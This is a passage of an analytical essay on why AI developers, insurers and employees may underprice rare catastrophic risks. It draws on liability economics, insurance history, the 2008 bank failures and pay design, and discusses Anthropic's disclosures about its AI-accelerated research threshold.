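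Trout's reason is that the simple model counts only the money a company has now and ignores its future profits. If a disaster destroyed Anthropic, its owners would lose the whole value of the company, even if a court could collect only part of that for the victims. The loss that deters the owners can therefore be much larger than the sum that compensates anyone. In the example above, the $1 billion precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $200 billion to lose, so it matters a great deal which figure the company uses:

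| Who decides | Loss they expect to bear | Expected saving from halving a 1% risk | Is the precaution worth $1 billion to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1,000 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| A company that counts only $131 billion in cash | $131 billion | $0.66 billion | No |
| A company that counts its full value of $965 billion | $965 billion | $4.8 billion | Yes |
| The same company, if there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone traces the disaster to it | $193 billion on average | $0.97 billion | No |
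| A company that would pay in full but thinks the risk is 0.1% | $1,000 billion | $0.5 billion, by its own estimate | No |

Judged by its full value, a very rich company would take nearly as much care as society wants against a disaster of this size. It would take much less care than society wants against a disaster on the scale of the pandemic. Halving a 1% chance of losing $16 trillion is worth $80 billion to society, but the company would pay at most $4.8 billion for it.

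Trout also worries about optimism because, as the last row shows, a company that underestimates the risk tenfold will spend as little as one that can pay only a tenth of the damage. More money or stricter liability would not correct the mistaken estimate. Founders of technology startups tend to be unusually confident, and investors reward them for taking risks. Competition then favors the most confident, since the company willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

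Trout emphasizes the race for market share. Suppose the $1 billion precaution also delayed a release and cost the company $5 billion in business. Even a company liable for all the harm would then refuse to take the precaution, because it would lose $6 billion to save $5 billion in liability. Society would lose much less from the delay, since competitors would serve many of the same customers. By contrast, fixing everyday faults such as invented facts wins business, so Trout expects companies to do it.

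Friedman also blames the race, citing Musk's statement that he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Anthropic's recent behavior fits this explanation better than it fits a shortage of money. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company has sped up its work even though its chief executive has called for slower progress. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as a plan to have AI improve itself so that the company doesn't lose to its competitors. If that reading is right, Anthropic's business plan includes reaching the point at which it says AI research becomes dangerous.

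Shared reputation makes a company less careful because its competitors would bear part of the damage from an accident. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the whole American nuclear industry suffered. Power companies responded by policing one another's safety, but their shared reputation also gave them a reason to hide faults. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, damaging evidence about both began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Trout expects AI developers to be in the same position, though no accident has yet tested this.

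### Caution before proof

AI companies have sometimes treated a safety margin as gone before they were sure it was. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use for help with weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm.

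Anthropic went further on sabotage risk. Its policy required a written case about this risk only once a model crossed a research threshold, and Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. It published a sabotage report anyway, because it had promised one for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Companies that cared only about early sales would have had little reason to take any of these precautions. Still, none of them kept a model off the market, so they cost far less than a long delay would have.

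On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share-sale filing that it had determined it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It said it had reached this conclusion from its expectations about future models and its general pace of progress, and not from observing its current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but said this assessment was uncertain.

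The two statements are compatible because there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, if the speedup is plausibly due largely to automation and seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If training normally became 9 times more effective in a year, doubling would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

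A threshold that depends on expectations gives earlier warning because, as Zinner points out, the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress shows up in test results. In its original October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

This is good evidence that developers don't always claim the largest margin they can. But outsiders can't check expectations as easily as test results. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts because of redactions. Zinner also found no separate announcement on Anthropic's newsroom or policy pages.

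Anthropic may have been candid partly because it was writing a share prospectus. Investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of a prospectus, so an omission there can cost the company more than one in a blog post. The admission may not have been entirely bad news for investors, since Anthropic is offering them faster research.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans at this point include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to search the records for threats, and testing its models' behavior more systematically. An outside reviewer must also examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. These measures are a real burden, but Anthropic holds that it cannot promise to follow alone the much stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

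### Developers and the three tests

Developers earn money from each release before anyone knows whether it will cause a disaster, and the risks accumulate across releases. Häggström warns against choosing an acceptable risk for one model and then applying it to the next. If each release carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, a catastrophe would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

The share of a loss that a developer escapes depends on how large the loss is. The owners of a company worth $965 billion have a strong reason to prevent a $20 billion accident if someone could trace it to them. The owners of any company would escape most of the cost of a pandemic. For losses between these extremes, the race between developers and the founders' optimism may matter more than the company's ability to pay.

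Buyers can see more of the risk than Structured Alpha's investors could, because the leading developers publish their thresholds and at least some of their reasoning. But buyers cannot see the evidence the developers redact.

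## Do insurers underprice rare AI disasters or refuse to cover them?

An insurer that would have to pay for an AI disaster has a reason to ask developers for the evidence they redact, and to charge more if that evidence is worrying. Outsiders could then judge the danger from the price. But they would underestimate the danger if the insurer charged too little, and insurers have several reasons to do that for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

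Competition is the most obvious reason insurers might underprice rare disasters. An insurer that charges $1 a year for cover when it should charge $2 will gain customers and have more premiums to invest until a disaster happens. A rival that charges $2 loses business every year, and may have closed by the time a disaster shows that its price was right. Trout notes that scholars who doubt insurers can make industries safer have collected cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win market share.

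Even insurers that try to charge the right price can end up charging too little, because customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose that covering a rare disaster costs $2 million a year on average. Five insurers estimate this cost independently, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $1 million and $3 million. All five are right on average, and each offers cover at its own estimate. With *n* insurers, the lowest offer averages

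1 + 2/(*n* + 1) million dollars.

With five insurers, the winning price is typically $1.33 million, which is a third too low. With ten, it falls to $1.18 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. An insurer can correct for it by adding a margin to its estimate (about $670,000 with five insurers), but it will rarely win a customer if its rivals don't do the same. Car insurers discover this kind of mistake from claims within a year or two, but it can last for decades when the disaster comes once in fifty years.

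The underwriter, the employee who decides which risks to accept and how much to charge, may also leave before a disaster happens. If she earns a bonus on the premiums she brings in and changes jobs after five years, she has a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of leaving before a disaster with a 2% yearly probability. Her employer could instead tie the bonus to the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. But in a year without a disaster, catastrophe cover has a loss ratio of zero however little she charged for it.

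### Reserves, ratings, reinsurance and capital

Insurers face more checks than the hedge fund managers who sold puts. They must keep reserves, which is money set aside to pay expected claims from events that have already happened. American accounting rules do not let them set aside reserves for a catastrophe that has yet to occur, so for tail risk they depend on capital, the amount by which their assets exceed their liabilities.

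The European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold enough capital to absorb a year's losses with 99.5% confidence, which leaves at most a 0.5% chance of running out of money each year. This rule would stop the seller in the opening example, who owned 10 and had a 2% chance each year of owing 100. Warren Buffett thought a catastrophe with a 2% yearly chance would put much of the American industry out of business. That is four times the risk of failure that the European rule allows, though American insurers follow different rules.

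A 99.5% threshold ignores the size of losses that have less than a 0.5% chance of happening in a year. If the seller had a 0.4% chance a year of owing 100 and no other business, the formula would require no capital, because the seller would have no loss in 99.6% of years. No real insurer's requirement would be zero, since insurers hold many risks at once and supervisors prescribe some catastrophe scenarios. Still, the rule treats an insurer that would fall slightly short in the worst year out of 200 the same as one that would owe a hundred times what it has. The rule also relies on an estimate of the probability, so an insurer that sincerely mistakes a 2% risk for a 0.4% one can comply for years.

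Rating agencies grade insurers on their ability to pay, and large customers often avoid those with poor grades, so an agency that notices underpricing can punish it with a lower grade before any disaster. But insurers pay for these ratings, just as bond issuers do. Reinsurers are probably a stricter check, because they take a share of the losses and can refuse business that looks underpriced. They also have to guess the probability of a disaster, though, and an insurer that passes on nearly all of a risk has less reason to price it carefully.

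### Nuclear insurers and the official estimate

To find out how well insurers do in practice, Trout reviewed their record with four kinds of catastrophe. He has an interest in the answer, since he works for an AI insurer and his article recommends a law that would give such insurers a much larger role. (His employer did not fund the research.)

Nuclear power is his strongest example. In 1957 Congress required the owners of nuclear plants to carry insurance and promised government money for losses beyond that coverage. Insurers pooled their capital in a single body, American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects each reactor and can add a surcharge to the premium. These surcharges have tended to agree with both the government regulator's findings and a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

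A 1981 study used nuclear insurers' premiums to estimate the risk they implied, which was serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government-commissioned study at the time, published in 1975, had estimated once in 20,000. If such an accident would use up $100 million of cover, the insurers' figure implies an annual premium of $250,000 for each reactor, while the official figure implies $5,000. Trout reports that a 1992 Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of past accidents showed the insurers' figure to be more accurate.

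The comparison makes the insurers look a little better than they should. By 1981 they had seen the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which happened four years after the official study came out. Premiums also include expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have thought the risk was lower than one in 400. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident, presumably because the plants became safer. A rate of one in 400 would have produced about ten. Still, the insurers did not underprice their cover.

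But nuclear insurers worked under unusual conditions. Their pool had no rival in the United States that could undercut it, so neither the winner's curse nor competition for market share applied, and it could recover from a large loss through decades of later premiums. It also capped its payouts, and the maximum has hardly grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation. Insurers priced the initial layer of nuclear disaster losses well and left the most extreme losses to the government.

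### Terrorism at no extra charge

American insurers underpriced terrorism before September 2001, typically including it in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September caused about $80 billion in damage and cost insurers $32.5 billion, the most any single event had cost them up to then. Even if they had expected an attack on that scale only once a century, they should have been collecting about $325 million a year to cover the expected loss.

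Trout thinks insurers completely failed to foresee this risk, but he also mentions earlier attacks, in the United States and elsewhere, that did hundreds of millions of dollars of damage and that American insurers barely reacted to. British insurers, by contrast, began to withdraw cover after the Irish Republican Army bombed the City of London in the early 1990s, and in 1993 the government backed a special pool to replace that cover. American insurers therefore knew the hazard existed but had not imagined its size. Competition may have kept the price at zero, since the first company to charge for terrorism cover could have lost customers to those that didn't.

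Insurers covered terrorism for free before the September 11 attacks. Afterwards, many refused to cover it at all, and customers who now feared an attack could hardly buy any protection. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, each dollar of cover cost more than 275 times as much as before. Trout and colleagues blame the sudden withdrawal of cover for freezing construction projects and grounding aircraft.

### Pandemics and cyberattacks

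Life insurers came through Covid fairly well. They had modelled epidemics for years, and European capital rules explicitly require them to allow for one. They were also lucky that Covid mostly killed older people, who are less likely to have large life policies.

Insurers that sold business interruption cover lost heavily. They hadn't foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Trout counts this as an unforeseen risk too. But an insurer that tried to exclude pandemics must have thought of them, so at least part of the failure was in how the policies were drafted.

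Trout's evidence on cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world and caused about $3 billion in insured losses. Yet American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4% that year, below their usual target of 40% to 60%, and premiums stayed stable. Trout infers that their premiums already accounted for the danger. But other insurers faced much of the NotPetya bill. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. Since cyber insurers mostly did not pay for NotPetya, their good results in 2017 cannot show that they had charged enough to cover such an attack.

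Cyber insurers also have not yet faced a worst-case loss. One 2023 estimate put the once-in-250-years loss for American insurers at $30 billion, ten times the cost of NotPetya. Even if the true chance of such a loss were 2% a year, five times that estimate, insurers would have had a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of avoiding one in the roughly twenty years the market has existed. Their low loss ratios so far are therefore consistent with underpricing rare disasters.

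Cyber claims surged in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their prices sharply. Trout attributes the surge to criminals who exploited the pandemic and the move to remote work, so he thinks insurers failed to foresee a pandemic's side effects rather than failed to price cyber risk. That may be partly right, but ransom attacks were already growing before the pandemic.

From these four histories he concludes that insurers price risks competently when they know about them but are unsure of the odds, and fail "ruinously" when a risk has never occurred to them. The broad contrast between nuclear power and the attacks of 2001 supports him, but the two categories are much easier to tell apart afterwards. Insurers already knew of terrorism and pandemics, yet in each case they missed how large the losses could be or how they would lead to claims. In the successful cases, insurers not only knew about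 the risk but had named it in the contract, charged for it and limited what each policy would pay.

### Policies that do not mention AI

Most insurance of AI does not meet those conditions. According to Trout and colleagues, most of insurers' exposure is in ordinary policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability. Insurers mostly wrote these policies before businesses used AI much, and they cover AI failures only because they don't exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers covered terrorism in roughly the same way in the summer of 2001, but AI use is growing much faster. Business spending on the most advanced models rose by over 300% in 2025.

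Insurers may not clearly understand what they are covering. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing AI agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that underwriters often trust their customers' risk management without much checking.

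Many insurers are now trying to stop covering AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard liability forms that most American insurers base theirs on, introduced an optional exclusion for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Allen counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that applied to exclude AI during the year, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Approval allows an insurer to add the exclusion when a policy comes up for renewal, but it does not mean that most businesses have already lost their cover.

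Insurers have a reasonable case for refusing coverage. The Berliner framework is a standard list of nine criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, found that generative AI failed three of them outright. The largest possible loss is too big, the frequency of losses is unknown, and insurers cannot see how their customers use the technology. Allen thinks the third failure matters most, because an insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones will attract the careless ones.

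Many losses may also occur at once. Lyons imagines a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line that passes thousands of defective items before anyone notices, leading to thousands of claims. A flaw in one model can likewise cause losses at many companies, since three providers' models underlie more than 80% of business uses of AI. Insurers have been warned about this risk, whereas AIG did not know that its mortgage pools were vulnerable in a similar way.

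### The new specialists

A few insurers are instead moving toward covering AI risks. In June 2026 the London firm CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. The reinsurer Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating it. Underwriters at Beazley ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. Armilla AI, Testudo Global and Trout's employer specialize in AI insurance. These companies examine the risks they charge for, as nuclear insurers did.

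Allen reports that the specialists also limit what they pay, with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. A limit of that size protects the insurer from any one customer's disaster but not from a disaster that many customers share. Suppose an insurer sold 1,000 policies with limits of $25 million, and a quarter of the customers relied on the same model. If a fault in that model used up all their cover, the insurer would owe 250 × $25 million = $6.25 billion. It could stay solvent by excluding failures at the model's provider, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now, but its customers would then have no cover for the event most likely to hit them together.

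It is unclear whether specialists will resist underpricing. They compete in a new market with little data, the conditions in which the winner's curse is worst. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's risk. They suggest that insurers set prices using tests of the AI system itself. This would be better than guesswork for common failures, but it would not help insurers price a one-in-a-million failure if the tests cannot detect it.

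### What Anthropic told investors

The largest developers need far more cover than the specialists offer. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained some insurance for new AI risks through the broker Aon. Reported amounts differed, but none exceeded about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that to settle a copyright case.

Anthropic warns in the filing for its share sale that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes reports that the company's warning about losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise applies to the industry as a whole. Insurers short of capacity could in principle raise more money, but an insurer without the expertise would not know what premium to charge.

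Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is not a forecast, but it does show that Anthropic has not passed its worst risks to anyone with a larger balance sheet. Sellers notes that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse someone else's losses without limit. A developer that gives an indemnity takes on others' risk much as an insurer does, but without an insurer's capital rules or policy limits.

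### Is retreat the opposite of selling tail risk?

An insurer that openly refuses to cover AI disasters is not taking premiums in exchange for bearing rare, large losses. AIG's shareholders and American taxpayers would have been much better off if AIG had refused to cover mortgage debt. Insurers are also withdrawing coverage before the first AI catastrophe, whereas they withdrew terrorism coverage only after a major attack.

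But the same insurer may be doing both at once, excluding AI from the policies it renews while its older ones still cover it silently. The three tests for harmful tail-risk selling give different results for each kind of policy:

| | Does the insurer collect before the risk resolves? | Does it escape much of the loss? | Can customers see the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy that does not mention AI | Yes, but with nothing added for AI | Above the policy limit, or if it runs out of capital | Barely, and the insurer may not see it either |
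| Ordinary policy that excludes AI | It collects nothing for AI | Yes, by agreement | They can read the exclusion, but its reach may be uncertain |
| Specialist AI policy | Yes | Above the limit, or if it runs out of capital | They know the limit, but not how many other customers rely on the same model |

Silent cover comes closest to the harmful kind of sale, although nobody intends it. The insurer has a clean record on AI, its underwriters have received their bonuses, and its customers believe they are protected against a loss that no one has priced. Unlike in Structured Alpha, the insurer isn't concealing anything from its customers, and unlike in AIG's swaps, policy limits usually cap the loss on each contract.

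Exclusions can also fail to work as intended. Business interruption insurers thought they had excluded pandemics, and the new AI forms leave plenty of room for dispute. The standard exclusion defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses". It is debatable whether that includes a camera system that only accepts or rejects parts. If courts read the exclusion narrowly, the insurer will owe money for a risk it believed it had excluded, while a broad reading could unexpectedly leave a customer without cover because it used a chatbot somewhere in a long chain of decisions.

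### Who holds the risk when insurers leave

When an insurer excludes AI, the business that used the AI bears the loss first. That business can try to recover from the developer, but Allen says model providers generally cap what they owe, which leaves the rest with the business and eventually with consumers. The uncapped indemnities in Anthropic's filing suggest that some partners have negotiated better terms.

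Losing its insurance should make a business more careful, and Allen argues that, for many companies, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. This may be true of a hospital or an engineering firm whose clients demand proof of insurance, but it is not true of the leading developers, which have kept releasing models while insured for a small fraction of what they could owe. Insurers' retreat therefore restrains ordinary users of AI more than it restrains the companies whose models could cause the largest disasters.

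It also removes an insurer that might have made those companies safer. The Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers can reduce harm despite moral hazard when their customers had too little reason to be careful in the first place. Its example is a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner has no reason to count the neighbours' benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. An insurer responsible for AI disasters at several developers would similarly gain from any safety measure that protected them all. If the insurer has only $25 million at stake, it has a reason to prevent accidents costing up to that amount, but a $25 billion disaster would cost it no more than a $25 million one.

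The developer's shareholders bear losses above the insured amount. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers shares to the public for the first time, so pension funds and small investors could soon hold part of a risk that professional insurers have declined. They will gain if the company prospers, and they can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Victims bear any remaining losses, or a government does if it decides to help them. Trout lists the expectation of government help, which economists call charity hazard, among the things that make companies less careful.

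Trout and colleagues doubt that ordinary insurance will ever cover society-wide disasters, and think covering them will require new institutions, such as a mutual owned by AI developers. They also worry about a worst case in which an AI catastrophe does about $100 billion of direct damage, insurers everywhere cancel their AI cover as they did with terrorism cover, and businesses that depend on AI can no longer operate normally. They estimate that the resulting slowdown could cost several trillion dollars. The estimate is speculative, but if it is roughly right, most of the loss would fall on people who never bought or sold AI insurance.

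## Would paying people differently make them take rare disasters seriously?

As insurers retreat, more depends on how careful developers are, and that depends on the individuals who work for them. A company worth $965 billion has a great deal to lose from a disaster, but the manager who approves a release has much less to lose and may have sold her shares or changed jobs before anything goes wrong.

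After 2008 many people blamed bankers' pay for the financial crisis, and American and European governments wrote new pay rules. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) point out that these rules were based on the assumption that pay had led executives to take excessive risks, but the evidence for that assumption is mixed.

### What bankers had to lose in 2008

The investment bank Bear Stearns sold itself cheaply to a rival in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September. Each bank's longtime chief executive lost nearly all the value of shares that had been worth more than $900 million at their peak. Some commentators concluded that pay could not be to blame, since nobody would knowingly bring such a loss on himself.

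Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, counted what the top five executives at each bank had taken out since 2000 (in 2009 dollars):

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of shares left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
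| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Anyone who held the banks' shares throughout those years lost most of their money, while the executives made large gains overall. Neither bank took back any of the bonuses. Yet the executives would have made far more if their banks had survived, and they kept many shares they could have sold, so they evidently did not see the collapse coming. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore claim only that the executives had an incentive to take too much risk, not that this incentive changed their decisions.

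Two banks are a small sample, but Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, assembled one of 98, of which 95 had complete pay data. They measured how many dollars each chief executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse in the crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if weak incentives had caused the losses. An increase of one standard deviation in the chief executive's stake was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or more options did no worse than others.

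The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no share sales during the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no case of a chief executive hedging against a fall in the share price. They concluded that the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders.

That is good evidence against the idea that bank chiefs cheated their shareholders, but their pay could still have encouraged too much risk. Shareholders in a heavily indebted bank keep the gains from a risky bet, while lenders and taxpayers bear any losses beyond the shareholders' stake. A chief executive who acted entirely in shareholders' interests would therefore take more tail risk than the public would want. Giving an AI company's staff shares similarly aligns their interests with those of its owners, who would avoid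 most of the losses from a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

Neither study could observe what bankers believed. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) inferred it from the homes bankers bought for themselves. They used the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference to select 400 mid-level managers who packaged or invested in mortgage debt, then looked up the managers' homes in public records. They compared the managers with 400 analysts who followed companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. Managers who expected a crash would have sold homes, or at least avoided buying more.

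The mortgage managers did the opposite. In 2005 they bought 12 second homes or more expensive homes for every 100 homeowners in their group, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers, though the difference from the lawyers could be chance. They were no quicker to sell before the crash, and by 2010 their housing investments had done significantly worse than those of either group. Rising incomes might explain some of the buying, but people who expected their bonuses to end would have bought more cautiously relative to their incomes, and the managers do not seem to have done so.

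Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether the managers had bet against housing in some other way. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, so they might have trusted house prices in their own neighbourhoods while doubting the loans they packaged. Still, most of them probably did not know a national crash was coming.

### Exploiters and optimists

Some people who sell tail risk know that it is large. Structured Alpha's lead manager doctored risk reports, which he would not have needed to do if he had thought the risk was small. Someone like him responds to incentives, so he has a reason to stop if he expects to lose more from a crash than he earns before it.

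A manager who sincerely underestimates a risk is harder to influence through pay. Suppose she thinks a disaster has a 0.01% chance when the true chance is 1%. She would then expect a $10 million penalty for the disaster to cost her only $1,000 on average. She needs better information about the risk, or someone who sees it differently and can overrule her. AIG's executives, who trusted a bad model, probably needed the same.

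Optimists can also end up running a company even when pay hasn't distorted anyone's judgment, because cautious people leave or never get the job. Trout has this worry about AI founders. Correcting one manager's beliefs then achieves little, since the next person promoted will probably be an optimist too. The remedy has to change who gets chosen, or give the decision to someone whose career did not depend on optimism.

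Paying people only if no disaster happens can even make this selection worse. Suppose a company offers two candidates $1 million, payable in ten years only if no disaster has happened. One candidate puts the risk at 2% a year and thinks she has an 82% chance of collecting, so she values the offer at about $820,000. The other puts the risk at 0.1% a year and values the offer at about $990,000, so will take the job for less.

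Cheng and colleagues note that bad incentives can distort beliefs, so a manager whose bonus depends on rising house prices may come to believe that they will keep rising. If so, better pay might improve people's judgment as well as their motives, though nobody can count on this happening quickly. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that even if optimism caused the 2008 crisis, bad incentives could cause the next one, so it makes sense to remove them without first settling what caused the last one.

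### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Bear Stearns and Lehman had already deferred part of their executives' pay. Executives generally had to wait five years before they could sell the shares they received, but most had served longer than that, so another batch became free to sell every year. With a five-year delay and equal yearly awards, someone who has worked at a bank for twenty years has at most a quarter of those awards locked up. Lehman also granted options that its executives could use as soon as the share price reached certain targets, which usually took less than a year.

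A longer delay would put more pay at risk. In January 2008 Rajan proposed deferring bonuses until investors could be reasonably sure that the profits were real. Young (2008), in *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency*, replied that this could take too long to be practical. In his example, a manager uses options to beat the share index by 5% a year, but has a 5% chance each year of losing everything. He must wait ten years for his bonus, which is 20% of the excess profit. The fund has about a 60% chance of surviving that long (0.95¹⁰). If it survives, having started with $100 million, and the index stayed flat, he would collect about $12.6 million for profits that came from luck.

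Under a clawback, unlike deferral, the manager gets the money first and may have to return it. That makes a clawback harder to enforce, since he may have spent or hidden the money. Even a perfectly enforced clawback only returns him to where he started. He still has a reason to gamble, because he could keep the bonus and has none of his own money at risk.

For this reason *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes that deferral and clawbacks will not end the gaming unless investors can also see what managers hold and how they trade. If Structured Alpha's investors had been able to see its hedges, for example, a contract could have cancelled the managers' bonuses years before the crash. An AI company could likewise cancel the bonus of a manager who skips a required test or conceals a bad result, without waiting for a disaster, but only if somebody could find out what the manager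 had done.

Regulators who require companies to defer pay may not get managers to control risk better, because companies can change the rest of the contract in response. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp modelled this for banks in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*. In their model, strict deferral rules always backfired. Moderate rules reliably made managers put more effort into controlling risk only if the managers had good enough alternatives elsewhere. Otherwise, the effect depended on how information about the risk emerged over time.

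### Why a bond that deters the unskilled deters the skilled

If a clawback can only reduce a manager's pay to zero, the next step is to make him pay some of his own money. *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* recommends that regulators consider a negative fee after very poor results, because managers who expect to stay only a few years have a reason to ignore the risk of sudden crashes. To make sure a manager can pay, investors could require him to post a bond, money he puts in escrow at the start and forfeits if the fund fails.

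Foster and Young thought penalties were the best remedy in theory, but then proved that penalties could not separate good managers from bad. Suppose a skilled manager can beat the benchmark by 3% a year, which would leave her with 34% more than the benchmark after ten years. If she has to post a $10 million bond, she gives up the extra $3.4 million she could have made by investing that money herself, so she will run the fund only if her fee is larger than that.

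An unskilled manager can fake the same results with options, as Oz did, and his chance of getting through the ten years is 1/*X*, or about 74%. If the fee is $3.4 million, he has a 74% chance of gaining $3.4 million and a 26% chance of losing $10 million. Both come to about $2.56 million in expectation, so he exactly breaks even. In general, if *B* is the bond and *F* the fee, the skilled manager takes part when

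*F* > *B*(*X* − 1),

and the unskilled one takes part when

*F*/*X* > *B*(1 − 1/*X*).

Multiplying both sides of the second condition by *X* gives the first. A larger bond raises the fee each manager requires by the same amount, so any contract that keeps the unskilled manager out also keeps the skilled one out. This result assumes that managers care only about their average winnings, and an unskilled manager who was afraid of losing his savings might stay away.

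Requiring managers to invest in their own funds doesn't solve the problem either. Since the unskilled manager's bets are fairly priced, his own stake keeps the same value on average, and he still collects fees from the other investors. He can also offset his stake with private trades.

Bonds should work better for AI evaluators. The proof depends on the skilled manager having a better use for the money than the unskilled one, but a careful evaluator isn't necessarily a good investor. The two evaluators from earlier approved models with a 1% and a 5% chance of causing a disaster, respectively. If careful testing costs an extra $200,000 per model, a bond of more than $5 million per model would make it worthwhile, because careful testing reduces the expected loss by 4% of the bond.

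But the required bond grows as the disaster becomes rarer. If the chances were 1 in 10,000 with careful testing and 5 in 10,000 without it, careful testing would reduce the expected loss by only 0.04% of the bond, so the bond would have to exceed $500 million. Few evaluators could raise that much, and those that could might not be the most careful. Bonds therefore discourage sloppy testing reasonably well for fairly common failures but poorly for rare ones.

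### A contract that discourages gambling

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more hopeful about pay. In their model, a manager and her investors both learn how skilled she is from her results. She can secretly add bets that earn nothing on average but make her look better for a while. Of all possible bets, the best for this purpose is to sell disaster insurance and add random noise so that investors cannot recognise the steady premium. The temptation is greatest when she is impatient and when a good reputation would bring in a lot of new money. Managers who began brilliantly and then disappointed are especially prone to gambling this way.

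Their solution is a long-term contract that changes the payment dates according to the manager's cumulative results, which a fixed delay, like the five years at Lehman, can't do. The contract also keeps the promised sum at least as large as what she could earn elsewhere, so she has no reason to leave or renegotiate.

This is consistent with Foster and Young, who asked whether a contract could keep unskilled people out, whereas Makarov and Plantin asked whether it could stop a manager from gambling once she was managing money. Makarov and Plantin's contract works because the effect of luck fades over time and investors learn how skilled she is. With AI disasters, learning this may take longer than anyone's career.

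### Personal liability

Personal liability would let a court take a manager's savings and house as well as her bonus. It works like a bond but ties up no money in advance, though somebody has to prove that she was at fault. Companies commonly buy insurance that pays these claims against their directors, which removes much of the deterrent unless the law limits such insurance.

Suppose an executive owns $50 million, and delaying a model's release would cost her a $1 million bonus. The model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster for which she would lose everything. Her expected loss from releasing it on time is $50,000, less than the bonus, so she releases it.

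Prison can punish people beyond what they can pay. But courts mostly reserve it for people who knew what they were doing or were reckless, so it deters people who knowingly exploit the risk more than those who sincerely believe it is small. Fear of prosecution may also lead cautious candidates to turn down the job, leaving it to someone who sees no danger.

### Cash for the people who judge risk

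AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, including some who assess whether a new model is safe. If an assessor's warning stops a release, her shares will probably fall. The simplest remedy is to pay her the same amount in cash.

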